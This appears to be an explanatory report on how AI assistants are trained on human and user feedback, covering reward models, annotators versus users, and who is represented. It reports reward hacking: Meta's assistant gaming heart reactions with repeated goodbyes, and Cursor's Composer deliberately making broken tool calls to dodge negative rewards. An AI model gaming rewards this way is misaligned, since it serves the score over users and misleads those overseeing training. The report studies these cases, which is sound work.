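# Whose preferences an AI assistant should follow: combining feedback from its users

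## How assistants learn from human preferences

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, which a company has trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. In part of that further training, people compare answers the model has written and say which they prefer, and the company adjusts the model to write more answers of the preferred kind. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People disagree about what a good answer is, and one assistant serves many people, so a company that uses RLHF also determines, on purpose or by default, whose preferences the assistant will follow.

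RLHF is now only one part of this later training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, lists it alongside imitation of example answers and practice on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems. According to Lambert, human preferences are now used largely for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. These are also the qualities that sensible people are most likely to disagree about.

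### One prompt and two answers

In Lambert's example, a user is panicking about a presentation they have to give the next day. The assistant could bluntly tell them to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Or it could warmly reassure them that panic is a normal reaction, then suggest one practice run and a couple of points for the audience to remember.

A model trained only on internet text might well produce neither, because it just continues text. So the company first trains it to imitate well-made answers in a question-and-answer format. The rest of the training starts from that version.

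A person sees the prompt with both answers and picks one, say the warm one. Companies collect judgments in this form because comparing two replies is often much easier than writing the ideal reply from scratch, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026). In its basic form, the record contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, but not the reason for the choice or how strongly the person felt.

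From many thousands of such records the company fits a reward model: a second language model, altered so that it puts out a single number for any prompt and answer. The usual fit relies on a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y preferred to y') = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y'))

Here y and y' are the two answers, r is the score, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If the warm answer scores 2 and the blunt one 1, the gap of 1 gives a 73% chance that a person picks the warm answer. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

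Fitting adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. A choice that was unlikely under the formula moves the two scores closer together by more than an expected choice moves them apart. For a single pair of answers, these changes cancel out when the formula's probability for each answer equals the share of people who chose it.

In the last stage the assistant writes answers to a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The quantity to be maximised, averaged over prompts and answers, is

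r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, π(y|x) is the probability that the assistant in training gives answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting point. The first term is the score. The second is a penalty for drift. An answer that is exactly as likely as it was at the start costs nothing, an answer that has become ten times as likely costs 2.3 times β, and β sets how much the company cares. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation. Without it, as Liu and colleagues explain, the assistant may wander far from its starting behaviour and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

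The strength of the penalty, β, also affects how much the assistant favors the majority when people disagree, although nobody voted on it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the ideal case where training reaches its optimum, the odds between two answers are multiplied by e raised to the power of the reward gap divided by β. Suppose the starting assistant gave the warm and the blunt answer equally often, and the gap is 1. With β at 1, the trained assistant is warm 73% of the time, which matches the share of people who wanted that. With β at 0.2, it is warm more than 99% of the time, even though the majority who wanted that was less than three to one.

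### Where disagreement turns into noise

The formula contains one r. It has no subscript for the person who made the choice, and everything contentious about the method starts there.

If 73 of a hundred people comparing the two answers to the panicking speaker pick the warm one, the fitted gap between the answers' scores is about 1. That result could come from a hundred people who all mildly prefer warmth but each pick the blunt answer about one time in four. It could equally come from 73 people who always want warmth and 27 who always want bluntness. Both cases produce the same records and scores. Averaging away the 27 blunt choices is reasonable in the first case, where they are slips, but in the second they are the considered wishes of 27 people, who will get an assistant they would not have chosen.

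Standard training assumes that everyone's preferences reflect a single true reward function, with some noise, as Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues explain in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). Halpern and colleagues say the method treats people as interchangeable. More data of the same kind may not help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that choices between two answers cannot reveal how preferences are distributed among people who differ, and that recovering the distribution requires rankings of three or more answers.

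For some prompts the assumption does no harm. Liu and colleagues use a real record from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several language models. The question was who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The record lists the second answer as preferred. Anyone who had picked Zuma would have been wrong, so a method that treats that choice as an error is correct.

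Some of the variation in any dataset is error of this sort. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions people who favour a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or a confident but false one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists fatigue, expertise, the wording of the task instructions and disagreement about values among the influences on the labels. The difficulty is that training treats a tired person's mistake and another person's settled conviction as the same kind of data.

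Newer methods that skip the reward model still have this problem. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the assistant directly on the comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO only makes the reward implicit and includes no theory of whose preferences count. When people's preferences differ, fitting the assistant to their comparisons is a way of combining those preferences, and in the idealised case Halpern and colleagues identify the voting rule it corresponds to.

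### Whom InstructGPT followed

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) established the three-stage recipe. OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, applied the recipe to its language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. It hired about 40 contractors and chose them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted sensitive content and how often they agreed with the researchers. The contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs to compare. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

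In a section titled "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues name three groups whose preferences shaped their model, rather than claiming to align it to humanity as a whole. The first is the contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, whose judgments depended on their instructions, on doing the work as a paid job and on who was paying them. The second is the researchers themselves, who wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. The third is OpenAI's customers, whose prompts made up most of the data. A customer may want things that the customer's own users do not, such as a model that keeps people on a platform as long as possible. The customers were also not a representative sample of any larger group, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist whose first members were its own employees.

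Any two contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, while random choices would agree 50% of the time. To save money, the team had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so for most prompts the data do not show whether a second person would have chosen differently.

Ouyang and colleagues recruited a second set of contractors who contributed no training data, and these contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones. The researchers also split the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the people they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. These results are good evidence that the model had not merely picked up the quirks of particular individuals. They are weaker evidence about users at large, because both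 sets of contractors came from the same vendors, and Ouyang and colleagues describe their contractors as clearly unrepresentative of the people who would use the model or be affected by it.

The paper does not claim that its contractors, researchers or customers were the right people to follow, and it says that one system cannot be trained to fit everyone's preferences at once. As possible remedies, it suggests giving more weight to members of a minority when a text affects that minority most, and building models that different groups can adapt to their own values.

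### Annotators and users

InstructGPT's contractors were annotators, people a company recruits, and usually pays, to judge a model's answers according to written instructions. A user is someone who talks to the finished assistant for their own purposes.

Annotators and users each know things the other doesn't. An annotator sees several answers side by side and has guidelines that may, for example, call for marking down falsehoods. But the annotator is judging answers to someone else's question, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator who sees only the prompt could misread what the user meant. The panicking speaker knows whether the blunt reply helped, while an annotator has to guess. Users, however, have no training as judges, usually see only one answer, and don't have to give feedback.

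Companies have since begun training on feedback from live users as well. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model on the heart emojis that users attach to answers and used it alongside two reward models based on annotators' judgments. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward. According to the same post, OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. A company therefore chooses both whose preferences to use and how much weight to give people's approval relative to its other goals.

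### Standing, measurement, aggregation

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020), which a journal accepted in 2017, before any of these systems existed, provides terms for such choices. Baum argues that the designers of any AI meant to take its ethics from the combined views of society must answer three questions: who is included (standing), how to find out each included person's views (measurement), and how to combine those views into the single one that the AI will act on (aggregation).

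Baum illustrates the first two, standing and measurement, with self-driving cars. A car that learns how to drive from its occupants gives standing to them but not to the people who breathe its exhaust. If it learns by watching an environmentalist who drives fast, it will speed, but if it learns from her answers to a questionnaire, it will save fuel. Either method could be defended as measuring her true view. For aggregation, Baum uses Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. It became obscene because a vocal minority talked to it a great deal, although many people did not want that.

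Baum argues that designers still face these questions if they let the AI work out the answers, because any procedure for doing so already includes some people and leaves out others. For example, women in the United States first gained the vote through a decision by men. He concludes that following society's views is a weaker basis for an AI's ethics than it looks. The argument seems decisive against designers who hope to avoid ethical choices altogether. It is weaker against the more modest idea that people should have some say in what affects them, since Baum grants that consulting people can reduce how far designers impose their own views, which may be well worth doing.

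InstructGPT learned from contractors who had passed a test (standing) and who ranked responses under written instructions (measurement), and one reward model was fitted to all the rankings together (aggregation). All three questions have to be answered again when the feedback comes from live users. This report starts with measurement: what a heart or a thumbs-down records, and whether people approve of what is good for them. Standing is partly a practical matter, because most users never press a button, and partly a matter of principle, because an assistant also affects people who never use it. Aggregation covers the implicit voting rule in pooled training (training that merges everyone's feedback without keeping track of who gave it), the weight of each person's feedback, and the option of fitting the assistant to each user instead of combining preferences. Baum's later paper, *Manipulating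 Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, adds that people can deliberately manipulate the values an AI is meant to learn, and an assistant that learns from anyone with an account gives them an easy way to try.

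## What users' reactions measure

Suppose the assistant sends the panicking speaker the warm answer. The speaker might tap a heart, type "thanks, but what do I say first?", close the app, or come back the next evening to rehearse. The company can log all of these reactions, but none of them is a choice of one answer over another, which is what a reward model normally learns from. To infer preferences from the log, the company has to assume something about why the speaker reacted that way, and each signal requires a different assumption.

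### The kinds of signal

Feedback is explicit when the user means to give a verdict, and implicit when the company infers a verdict from other behaviour. Engineers use these terms loosely. Han and colleagues, for example, call Meta's heart emoji an implicit signal, although someone who taps a heart surely means to approve of something.

| Signal | What the log contains | What has to be true for it to show a preference |
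|---|---|---|
| Buttons and emoji | A tap on a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down under one answer | The tap is about that answer and not the whole conversation, and silence means less approval than a tap |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two answers the user picked | The user read both, and picked by the standard they apply in ordinary use |
| Follow-up message | What the user typed next | A correction or repeated request is a complaint about the last answer, not a new wish |
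| Kept or undone edit | Whether the assistant's change to a file is still there later | The user looked at the change and left it because it was good |
| Continuing or returning | Whether the user replies within minutes, or opens the app on a later day | People come back because the answers served them |

The main difficulty with buttons is knowing what it means when a user doesn't tap one. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that such data contain no definite negatives, because a user who taps nothing may have disliked the answer or may just not have bothered. Some answers also draw reactions more readily than others. A good joke will probably get more hearts than a correct train time, even if both satisfy people equally well. If a company counts every answer without a heart as a bad one, it partly trains the assistant to give answers that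 people react to, whether or not they are better. The paper proposes a statistical correction for both problems and reports more accurate reward models with it.

Side-by-side choices avoid the problem of silence, but people usually make them in an atypical setting. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and rank the answers. These conversations make up the LMSYS dataset. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) note in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that people go there to test models. The Arena conversations are shorter and have more edge cases and ill-defined tasks than those in WildChat, a collection of logs from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in return for sharing what they typed.

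Continuing a conversation is perhaps the most ambiguous signal. One Meta team tried counting a reply within ten minutes as a sign of satisfying content, but people also reply to wrong answers, and a user who closes the app may have got exactly what they needed.

Researchers have also begun to study subtler reactions. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid workers as they questioned language models and rated the answers. Reward models given only the text correctly predicted which of two answers a worker preferred about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A model that also used mouse and gaze data reached 64%. Mouse data helped most with long answers, because people have to scroll through them. The finding is promising, but the researchers still needed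 the workers' stated preferences to tell whether a lingering cursor meant interest or confusion.

### How an annotator's label differs

Annotators' instructions can be specific. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's annotators read a character's description and the conversation so far, and their tasks include ranking alternative replies by how engaging they are. They also answer set questions, which always include whether a reply refused needlessly and whether it repeated a stock phrase. A user's thumbs-up could be about any of these things or something else.

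However, instructions do not guarantee that annotators will agree. When three annotators judged the same pairs of replies, a reward model trained on their labels predicted one randomly chosen annotator's label with around 60% accuracy, barely better than before training. On pairs where all three had agreed, training raised accuracy from 67% to between 71% and 73%. Much of what looks like noise in users' reactions therefore also appears in trained annotators' judgments, at least for a question as subjective as whether a reply is engaging.

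Users usually lack the second answer that annotators compare against, so Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model can be trained without it. They took comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic, deleted one answer from every pair and labelled the remaining one good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at predicting new comparisons than one trained on the full pairs. This shows that reward models can be trained without pairs, but not that people can judge as well without them, because the annotators who produced the labels had seen both answers.

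Users have a stake in the answers they get. Someone who asks for help with a speech has to give it the next day, whereas an annotator gets paid whichever answer they choose. That stake makes users care whether an answer works, but it can also give them reasons to praise a bad one. In the LMSYS logs, Liu, Zhang and Choi found that some users who were trying to get past a model's safety rules praised it to encourage harmful answers.

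Whether a user or an annotator can better check an answer depends on the task. A programmer can run the code, which an annotator with a few minutes per item may not have time to do. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together usually doesn't know, so an annotator with medical training and a reference book would be a better judge.

Finally, a company selects the prompts that annotators see, whereas users choose what to react to. Meta's character team required at least a tenth of its sampled conversations to be at their first turn and capped each character's share at 3%. Users' hearts, according to Han and colleagues, cluster in bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. The next section covers which users react at all.

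### Training an assistant on hearts

The study by Han and colleagues is an unusually detailed public account of a company training a large assistant on such taps. To choose a signal, they checked whether new users of the Meta AI chatbot who gave more hearts, thumbs-up or thumbs-down on their first day were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days later. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of answers with a heart went with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase went with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. Meta chose hearts as the signal to train on.

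The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but it still shows only a correlation. People who already like chatbots may be more likely both to tap hearts and to return. The analysis also assumes that returning is a measure of satisfaction.

Next the team built a reward model that estimates the probability that an answer will get a heart. They trained it on a million live examples, each made up of an answer, up to ten turns of the conversation before it, and a label of 1 if the user had tapped a heart and 0 if not. Answers that users were happy with but didn't tap a heart for were therefore labeled 0. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, or roughly a thousand in a random million, so the team oversampled answers with hearts until they made up a tenth of the data.

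The resulting model predicted hearts well. Given one answer with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score for each version's answers to a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in Meta's live tests. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, even though users gave hearts to facts they believed to be correct. Han and colleagues concluded that the model would probably be useful only for improving tone and style.

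They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that differed only in how much the predicted hearts counted. The scores for helpfulness and safety, both learned from annotators, kept weights of 0.7 and 0.3, while the predicted hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to one of the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
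|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gain of 28% amounts to 280 extra hearts per million answers. The 95% confidence interval for the gain of 9.7% runs from about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. This calculation treats every prompt as independent, but Meta randomised users, who may each send many prompts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

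Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. A percentage of a reward score means little, but the helpfulness model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that an annotator would prefer one to the other. For two answers separated by the larger drop, 0.25, the formula predicts that an annotator would prefer the one from the version without heart training about 56% of the time. For the smaller drop, the figure is about 52%. If the helpfulness model is right, the loss is noticeable at the high weight and slight at the low one.

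Safety declined because few people tap a heart when an assistant refuses a request, even when it is right to refuse, so the reward model gave proper refusals low scores. The team tried filtering these cases out of the training data, but this made little difference, so they left them in and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them. The rate of safety violations still rose by more than a percentage point in both versions.

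The assistant became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, although the length of its answers hardly changed. The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Both versions ended their answers with a question about half as often as before and tended to close the conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, since people often tap one as they leave. With the high weight, the assistant overused endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and in one exchange it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

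This is an example of reward hacking, in which training finds a way to raise the score without improving what the score was supposed to measure. Meta had picked hearts as a signal because the people who used them tended to come back. Users often give hearts at the end of a good conversation, but training led the model to produce the ending without the good conversation. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, but they left this for later work.

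### Four biases in chat signals

Nie and colleagues, the other Meta team, which built the AI characters, reached a less favourable conclusion about the same kind of data. They trained models to predict five signals: continuing within ten minutes, hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and written feedback. The models for continuing and for thumbs-up mostly agreed about which versions of the chatbot were better with the reward model built on annotators' comparisons. But the team judged user-signal models unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

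Users tend to give feedback late. They often skip the thumbs-up when the assistant asks a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows, so a reward model trained on thumbs-ups favours long answers over questions. Feedback is also concentrated at the end of conversations, amid thanks and good-nights, which makes flattery look like quality. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between activities, such as romantic role-play and making images, so a reward model can predict reactions well by identifying the activity without assessing the reply. The model also gives too much weight to the mood of earlier turns when scoring the latest reply.

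The first two biases match what happened with hearts, where the assistant asked fewer questions and said more goodbyes. These distortions are more credible because two teams saw them in different products. However, both teams worked at Meta, and Nie and colleagues give no measurements for the four biases.

They also cite a failed version, the twelfth of fifteen, as a reason for caution. One reward model scored this version's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user conversations, which was unusually high, but only 43.7% of the time on internal test conversations. In live use, the amount of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Because annotators' comparisons were the main component of the reward in this project, the failure does not isolate the effect of users' signals, but it is a warning against optimizing any learned reward too far.

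The team still used the signals when choosing replies for the next model to imitate. The assistant wrote several candidate replies to a prompt, and the team ranked them partly by the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of the user continuing, then picked good ones. Used this way, the signals help choose among replies that the model already writes, and training is less likely to produce strange new replies that score well.

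The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured success differently. Han and colleagues mainly counted hearts, the same signal they had trained on, and when they gave that signal a low weight, they got more hearts with modest drawbacks. Nie and colleagues measured how much people used the product. Although their stated aim was engagement, they did not trust taps enough to train on them directly.

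### Edits that survive

Users have more at stake when they keep a change to a program they are working on than when they tap a button, because the change has consequences. The company Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, trains its coding model Composer partly on such behaviour. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from people's use of it, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and releases it again.

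Cursor reports that, in a live comparison, the assistant's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and the post gives no baselines, sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are closer to what a programmer wants than a heart reaction is, but an edit can also stay in the code because nobody looked at it.

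Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards. The model acts on a user's files through commands called tool calls, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Because a discarded example couldn't earn a negative reward, Composer began deliberately making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the model's edits, and Composer couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed that the rate of editing was falling and changed the reward.

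The opposite happened in the chat products, where training on taps penalised clarifying questions. People presumably want an assistant to ask when a request is ambiguous and to get on with it otherwise. Neither reward measured whether the assistant did this, and each raised or lowered the number of questions because of how the company had recorded and scored the behaviour.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training has a built-in safeguard because people trying to get work done will not put up with a model that cheats, whereas in a simulation it just gets a higher score. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must lead to a better model. That is true, but in the two hacks the reward did not capture what users wanted. The company says it discovered the hack involving clarifying questions through its own monitoring. Live users make some kinds of cheating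 easier to notice, but only if someone is watching figures other than the reward.

### What people type next

Follow-up messages can include a reason, unlike taps and surviving edits. The speaker who replies "too long, just give me the opening line" has told the company what was wrong. Researchers outside the companies can study such messages too, because the WildChat and LMSYS logs are public.

How often follow-ups contain feedback depends on what researchers count. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in more than a million WildChat conversations. They found that 1.25% were praise and about 26.5% were further attempts at the same request with some feedback or clarification. After the fifth turn, the share of such attempts rose to 83%. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, used narrower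 criteria, such as thanks, requests for revision and complaints about factual errors, and found signals in about 12.8% of 148,715 WildChat conversations with more than one turn. Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn on.

All three studies find far more dissatisfaction than praise. Shi and colleagues counted 27,711 dissatisfied messages and 8,186 satisfied ones. But the high estimates depend on a broad definition of feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi take a request to label the vertical axis of a plot to imply that the first plot fell short, but the user might equally have liked the plot and then thought of an improvement.

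An experiment in the same paper suggests that this ambiguity matters. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrote answers that had drawn negative feedback, using that feedback. It also answered the original requests afresh without the feedback. On the LMSYS data, a reward model preferred the rewritten answer 48% of the time when given both the request and the follow-up, but 19% of the time when given only the original request. The rewrite served a wish that the user expressed only after the first answer, and that another person asking the same question may not share.

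Training on these messages had mixed results. The simplest approach is to make answers like the praised ones more likely and answers like the criticised ones less likely. Doing this with LMSYS data did not improve the score of one small model, Vicuna-7B, on MT-Bench, a test of 80 short questions written by people. On WildBench, a harder test drawn from real requests, the model's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3. Training small models to imitate the feedback-based rewrites worked better on MT-Bench, where it beat imitation of fresh answers to randomly chosen prompts in three of four combinations of model and dataset. On WildBench it did worse in all four, in one case scoring 31.8 against 56.2. Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that the harder requests already state clearly what the person wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows those requests less closely.

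Praise is also a doubtful guide, because users can give it for very different reasons. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. When the researchers read examples, they found that users tended to praise a model for complying with an improper request. In WildChat, however, the prompts that led to praise were also the best written, perhaps because those users were thanking the model for good work on a hard, specific task.

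Jin and colleagues report clearer gains, which their filtering of the training data helps explain. They too had a model rewrite criticised answers in light of the user's follow-up, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. They kept only rewrites that an existing reward model scored at least as high as the original, and also filtered for overall quality. Performance on held-out WildChat conversations improved by 23.4 points with the filters and by 2.5 without them. Nearly all of the benefit therefore depended on using another model to select which users' feedback to train on.

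Another comparison in their results separates the effect of the feedback from that of the extra training. On the held-out conversations, an AI judge preferred the untrained model's answers to the original ChatGPT answers 32.5% of the time. This rose to 46.3% after training on rewrites made without user feedback, and to 52.0% after training on rewrites made with it. The users' comments therefore account for less than a third of the improvement.

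### Whether users' signals are more authentic

The case for learning from users is partly that they are numerous and their feedback is cheap, and partly that their feedback is authentic. Jin and colleagues argue that annotation records annotators' opinions in unnatural situations, while real conversations show what matters to people through what they discuss, revise and ask again. Shi and colleagues also say that annotators' preferences often differ from those of real users.

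Part of this is clearly right. Users make their own requests in the middle of real tasks, and no guideline tells them what to value. Having a variety of users also helps. Jin and colleagues trained one model on conversations from 1,268 people and another on an equal amount of data from ten people, and the first model did better. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from 186,000 instances of feedback in WildChat. They report that it matched or surpassed conventional reward models and improved as the number of users grew.

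But conversations lose much of their authenticity when researchers turn them into training data. In the main version of WildFeedback, the rejected answer in each pair is one that a real user disliked, but GPT-4 wrote the preferred answer afterwards from its own summary of the user's wishes, and the user never saw it. Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with answers from the model they were training, so people in their data appear to react to answers they never received. Both choices are reasonable engineering, but the result is still a language model's interpretation of what users wanted, made under instructions from researchers, and it needs checking as much as an annotator's label does.

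A sincere reaction can also be uninformed. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models work through tasks by day and train each night on the attempts a judge accepted. One kind of judge was a separate model that accepted attempts based on a simulated user's reactions. In an online shopping task, where the user knew whether the purchase was right, an early version of this judge counted polite surrender ("thanks for trying") as success, and three of five runs collapsed. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, it kept four of five runs close to the results of training on true outcomes, but their performance declined over longer periods as usable lessons became scarce.

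In a customer-service task, the simulated customers saw only the conversation, not the database that the assistant was supposed to update. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. The experiment used simulated customers and very small models, so the 80% is not an estimate for deployed chatbots. The same error could also happen with real customers and larger models, because the thanks were sincere and the customers did not know that the job had not been done. An annotator with access to the database could have seen the failure.

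Users are probably the best available judges of an answer's tone and of whether it addressed what they were asking, and a company that ignored them would be guessing. They are less reliable judges of whether a statement is true or a task is complete, unless they can check for themselves, as a programmer can by running code.

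## Which users are heard

A company learns only from users whose reactions reach its training data. Representativeness is how closely these users match the population the company takes them to speak for. That population could be all its users, counting each person once; all conversations, so that someone who talks to the assistant all day counts many times; or everyone, including people who have never used the assistant.

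The choice can matter a lot. Suppose 900 people have one conversation a week each and 100 people have 20 each. The busy 100 make up 10% of users but account for 2,000 of the 2,900 conversations, or 69%. A random sample of conversations would overrepresent these users, even though it would represent the conversations well. A later section discusses whether frequent users deserve the extra weight.

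People drop out at several points between the population and the training set. Some never use the assistant, some do not let the company train on their chats, most never give feedback, and the company discards some of the feedback it gets. This matters if the people who drop out want different things from those who remain, and at each point there are reasons to think they do.

### Who uses the assistant

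ChatGPT had reached about 10% of the world's adults by July 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and other economists at OpenAI and elsewhere. The paper estimates, in a passage quoted in Belshaw's *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*, that about 80% of active users had typically masculine first names in the months after the launch in late 2022. By June 2025 the figure was 48%. People under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults.

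By June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly used a language other than English, according to OpenAI data reported in Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English*. In OpenAI's worldwide figures for September 2026, people aged 18 to 24 sent about 31% of the messages from users who had stated their age, and people aged 35 to 54 sent 28.4%. Mikolaj, who relays these figures in *Ako Slováci používajú umelú inteligenciu?* ("How do Slovaks use artificial intelligence?"), warns that they are shares of messages, not of people, since one active user can send more messages than several others combined.

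Feedback therefore goes out of date. A reward model trained on reactions from early 2023 would reflect the tastes of a group that was about four-fifths male, judging by first names, and would leave out most of today's users, who started using the assistant later.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of the 2025 paper, says ChatGPT's users have come to resemble the adult population. That is fair for gender, but young people still sent a disproportionate share of the messages. The figures also exclude people who use ChatGPT through an employer's or a university's account. The 2025 sample contained only logged-in adults on consumer plans, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, and the newer data in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also cover only individual plans.

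### Whose chats a company may use

A company may train only on the conversations that the law, its own terms and each user's settings allow. AI companies commonly exclude business customers' conversations from training by default and let people with personal accounts opt out. These rules differ between companies and change often, but almost any of them excludes some kinds of people and tasks more than others.

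If business accounts stay out of training, and subscribers who handle confidential documents switch training off, the remaining conversations will underrepresent work. In the September 2026 figures that Mikolaj cites, 24.7% of messages on ChatGPT's free plan concerned work, compared with 68.1% on Pro, one of the paid individual plans. The people who opt out may also want different things from an assistant. A lawyer who refuses to share her chats might care more about precision and less about friendliness than the people whose chats are used.

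The default setting also affects whose feedback the company gets. Having users opt out leaves out mainly people who care about privacy and know where to find the setting, while having them opt in leaves out everyone who ignores the question. A company that excludes minors' chats to protect minors will also learn nothing from teenagers about which answers help them.

These exclusions may well be right, but they make the feedback less representative, and collecting more of it from the people who agreed does not help.

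### Who reacts

In most conversations that a company may use, users give no explicit rating. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 programmers at Google who used Cider Chat, an assistant built into the company's internal code editor. The programmers had about 6,300 conversations with about 36,000 turns, and they gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 turns, roughly one rating for every two people. These ratings covered 0.6% of turns and appeared in 2% of conversations. Hearts on Meta's chatbot were even rarer, at about 0.1% of messages.

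Nam and colleagues looked for more feedback by having a language model judge the tone of what the programmers typed next. It found praise or frustration in about 8% of turns, with about 7% negative and 1% positive. This gives a company far more feedback, but again from people who express their feelings in a particular way. People who wrote neutrally may also have been pleased or annoyed.

People who volunteer feedback also tend to have had unusual experiences. *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (Zhu, Lo and colleagues, 2022) explains that customers on shopping and travel sites rate a purchase more often when it was very good or very bad. The customers who say nothing are sometimes called the silent majority. If the same holds for assistants, a company will learn a lot about answers that delighted or infuriated people and little about adequate ones.

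Before counting any thumbs ratings, Nam and colleagues limited the Cider Chat study's sample to users with more than ten requests. They based this threshold on the median, so roughly the less active half of users had no chance of inclusion. They wanted to avoid trivial uses, such as typing a greeting to see what happens, but the threshold also excludes any programmer who asked three serious questions, got three bad answers and gave up.

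### Heavy users and people who leave

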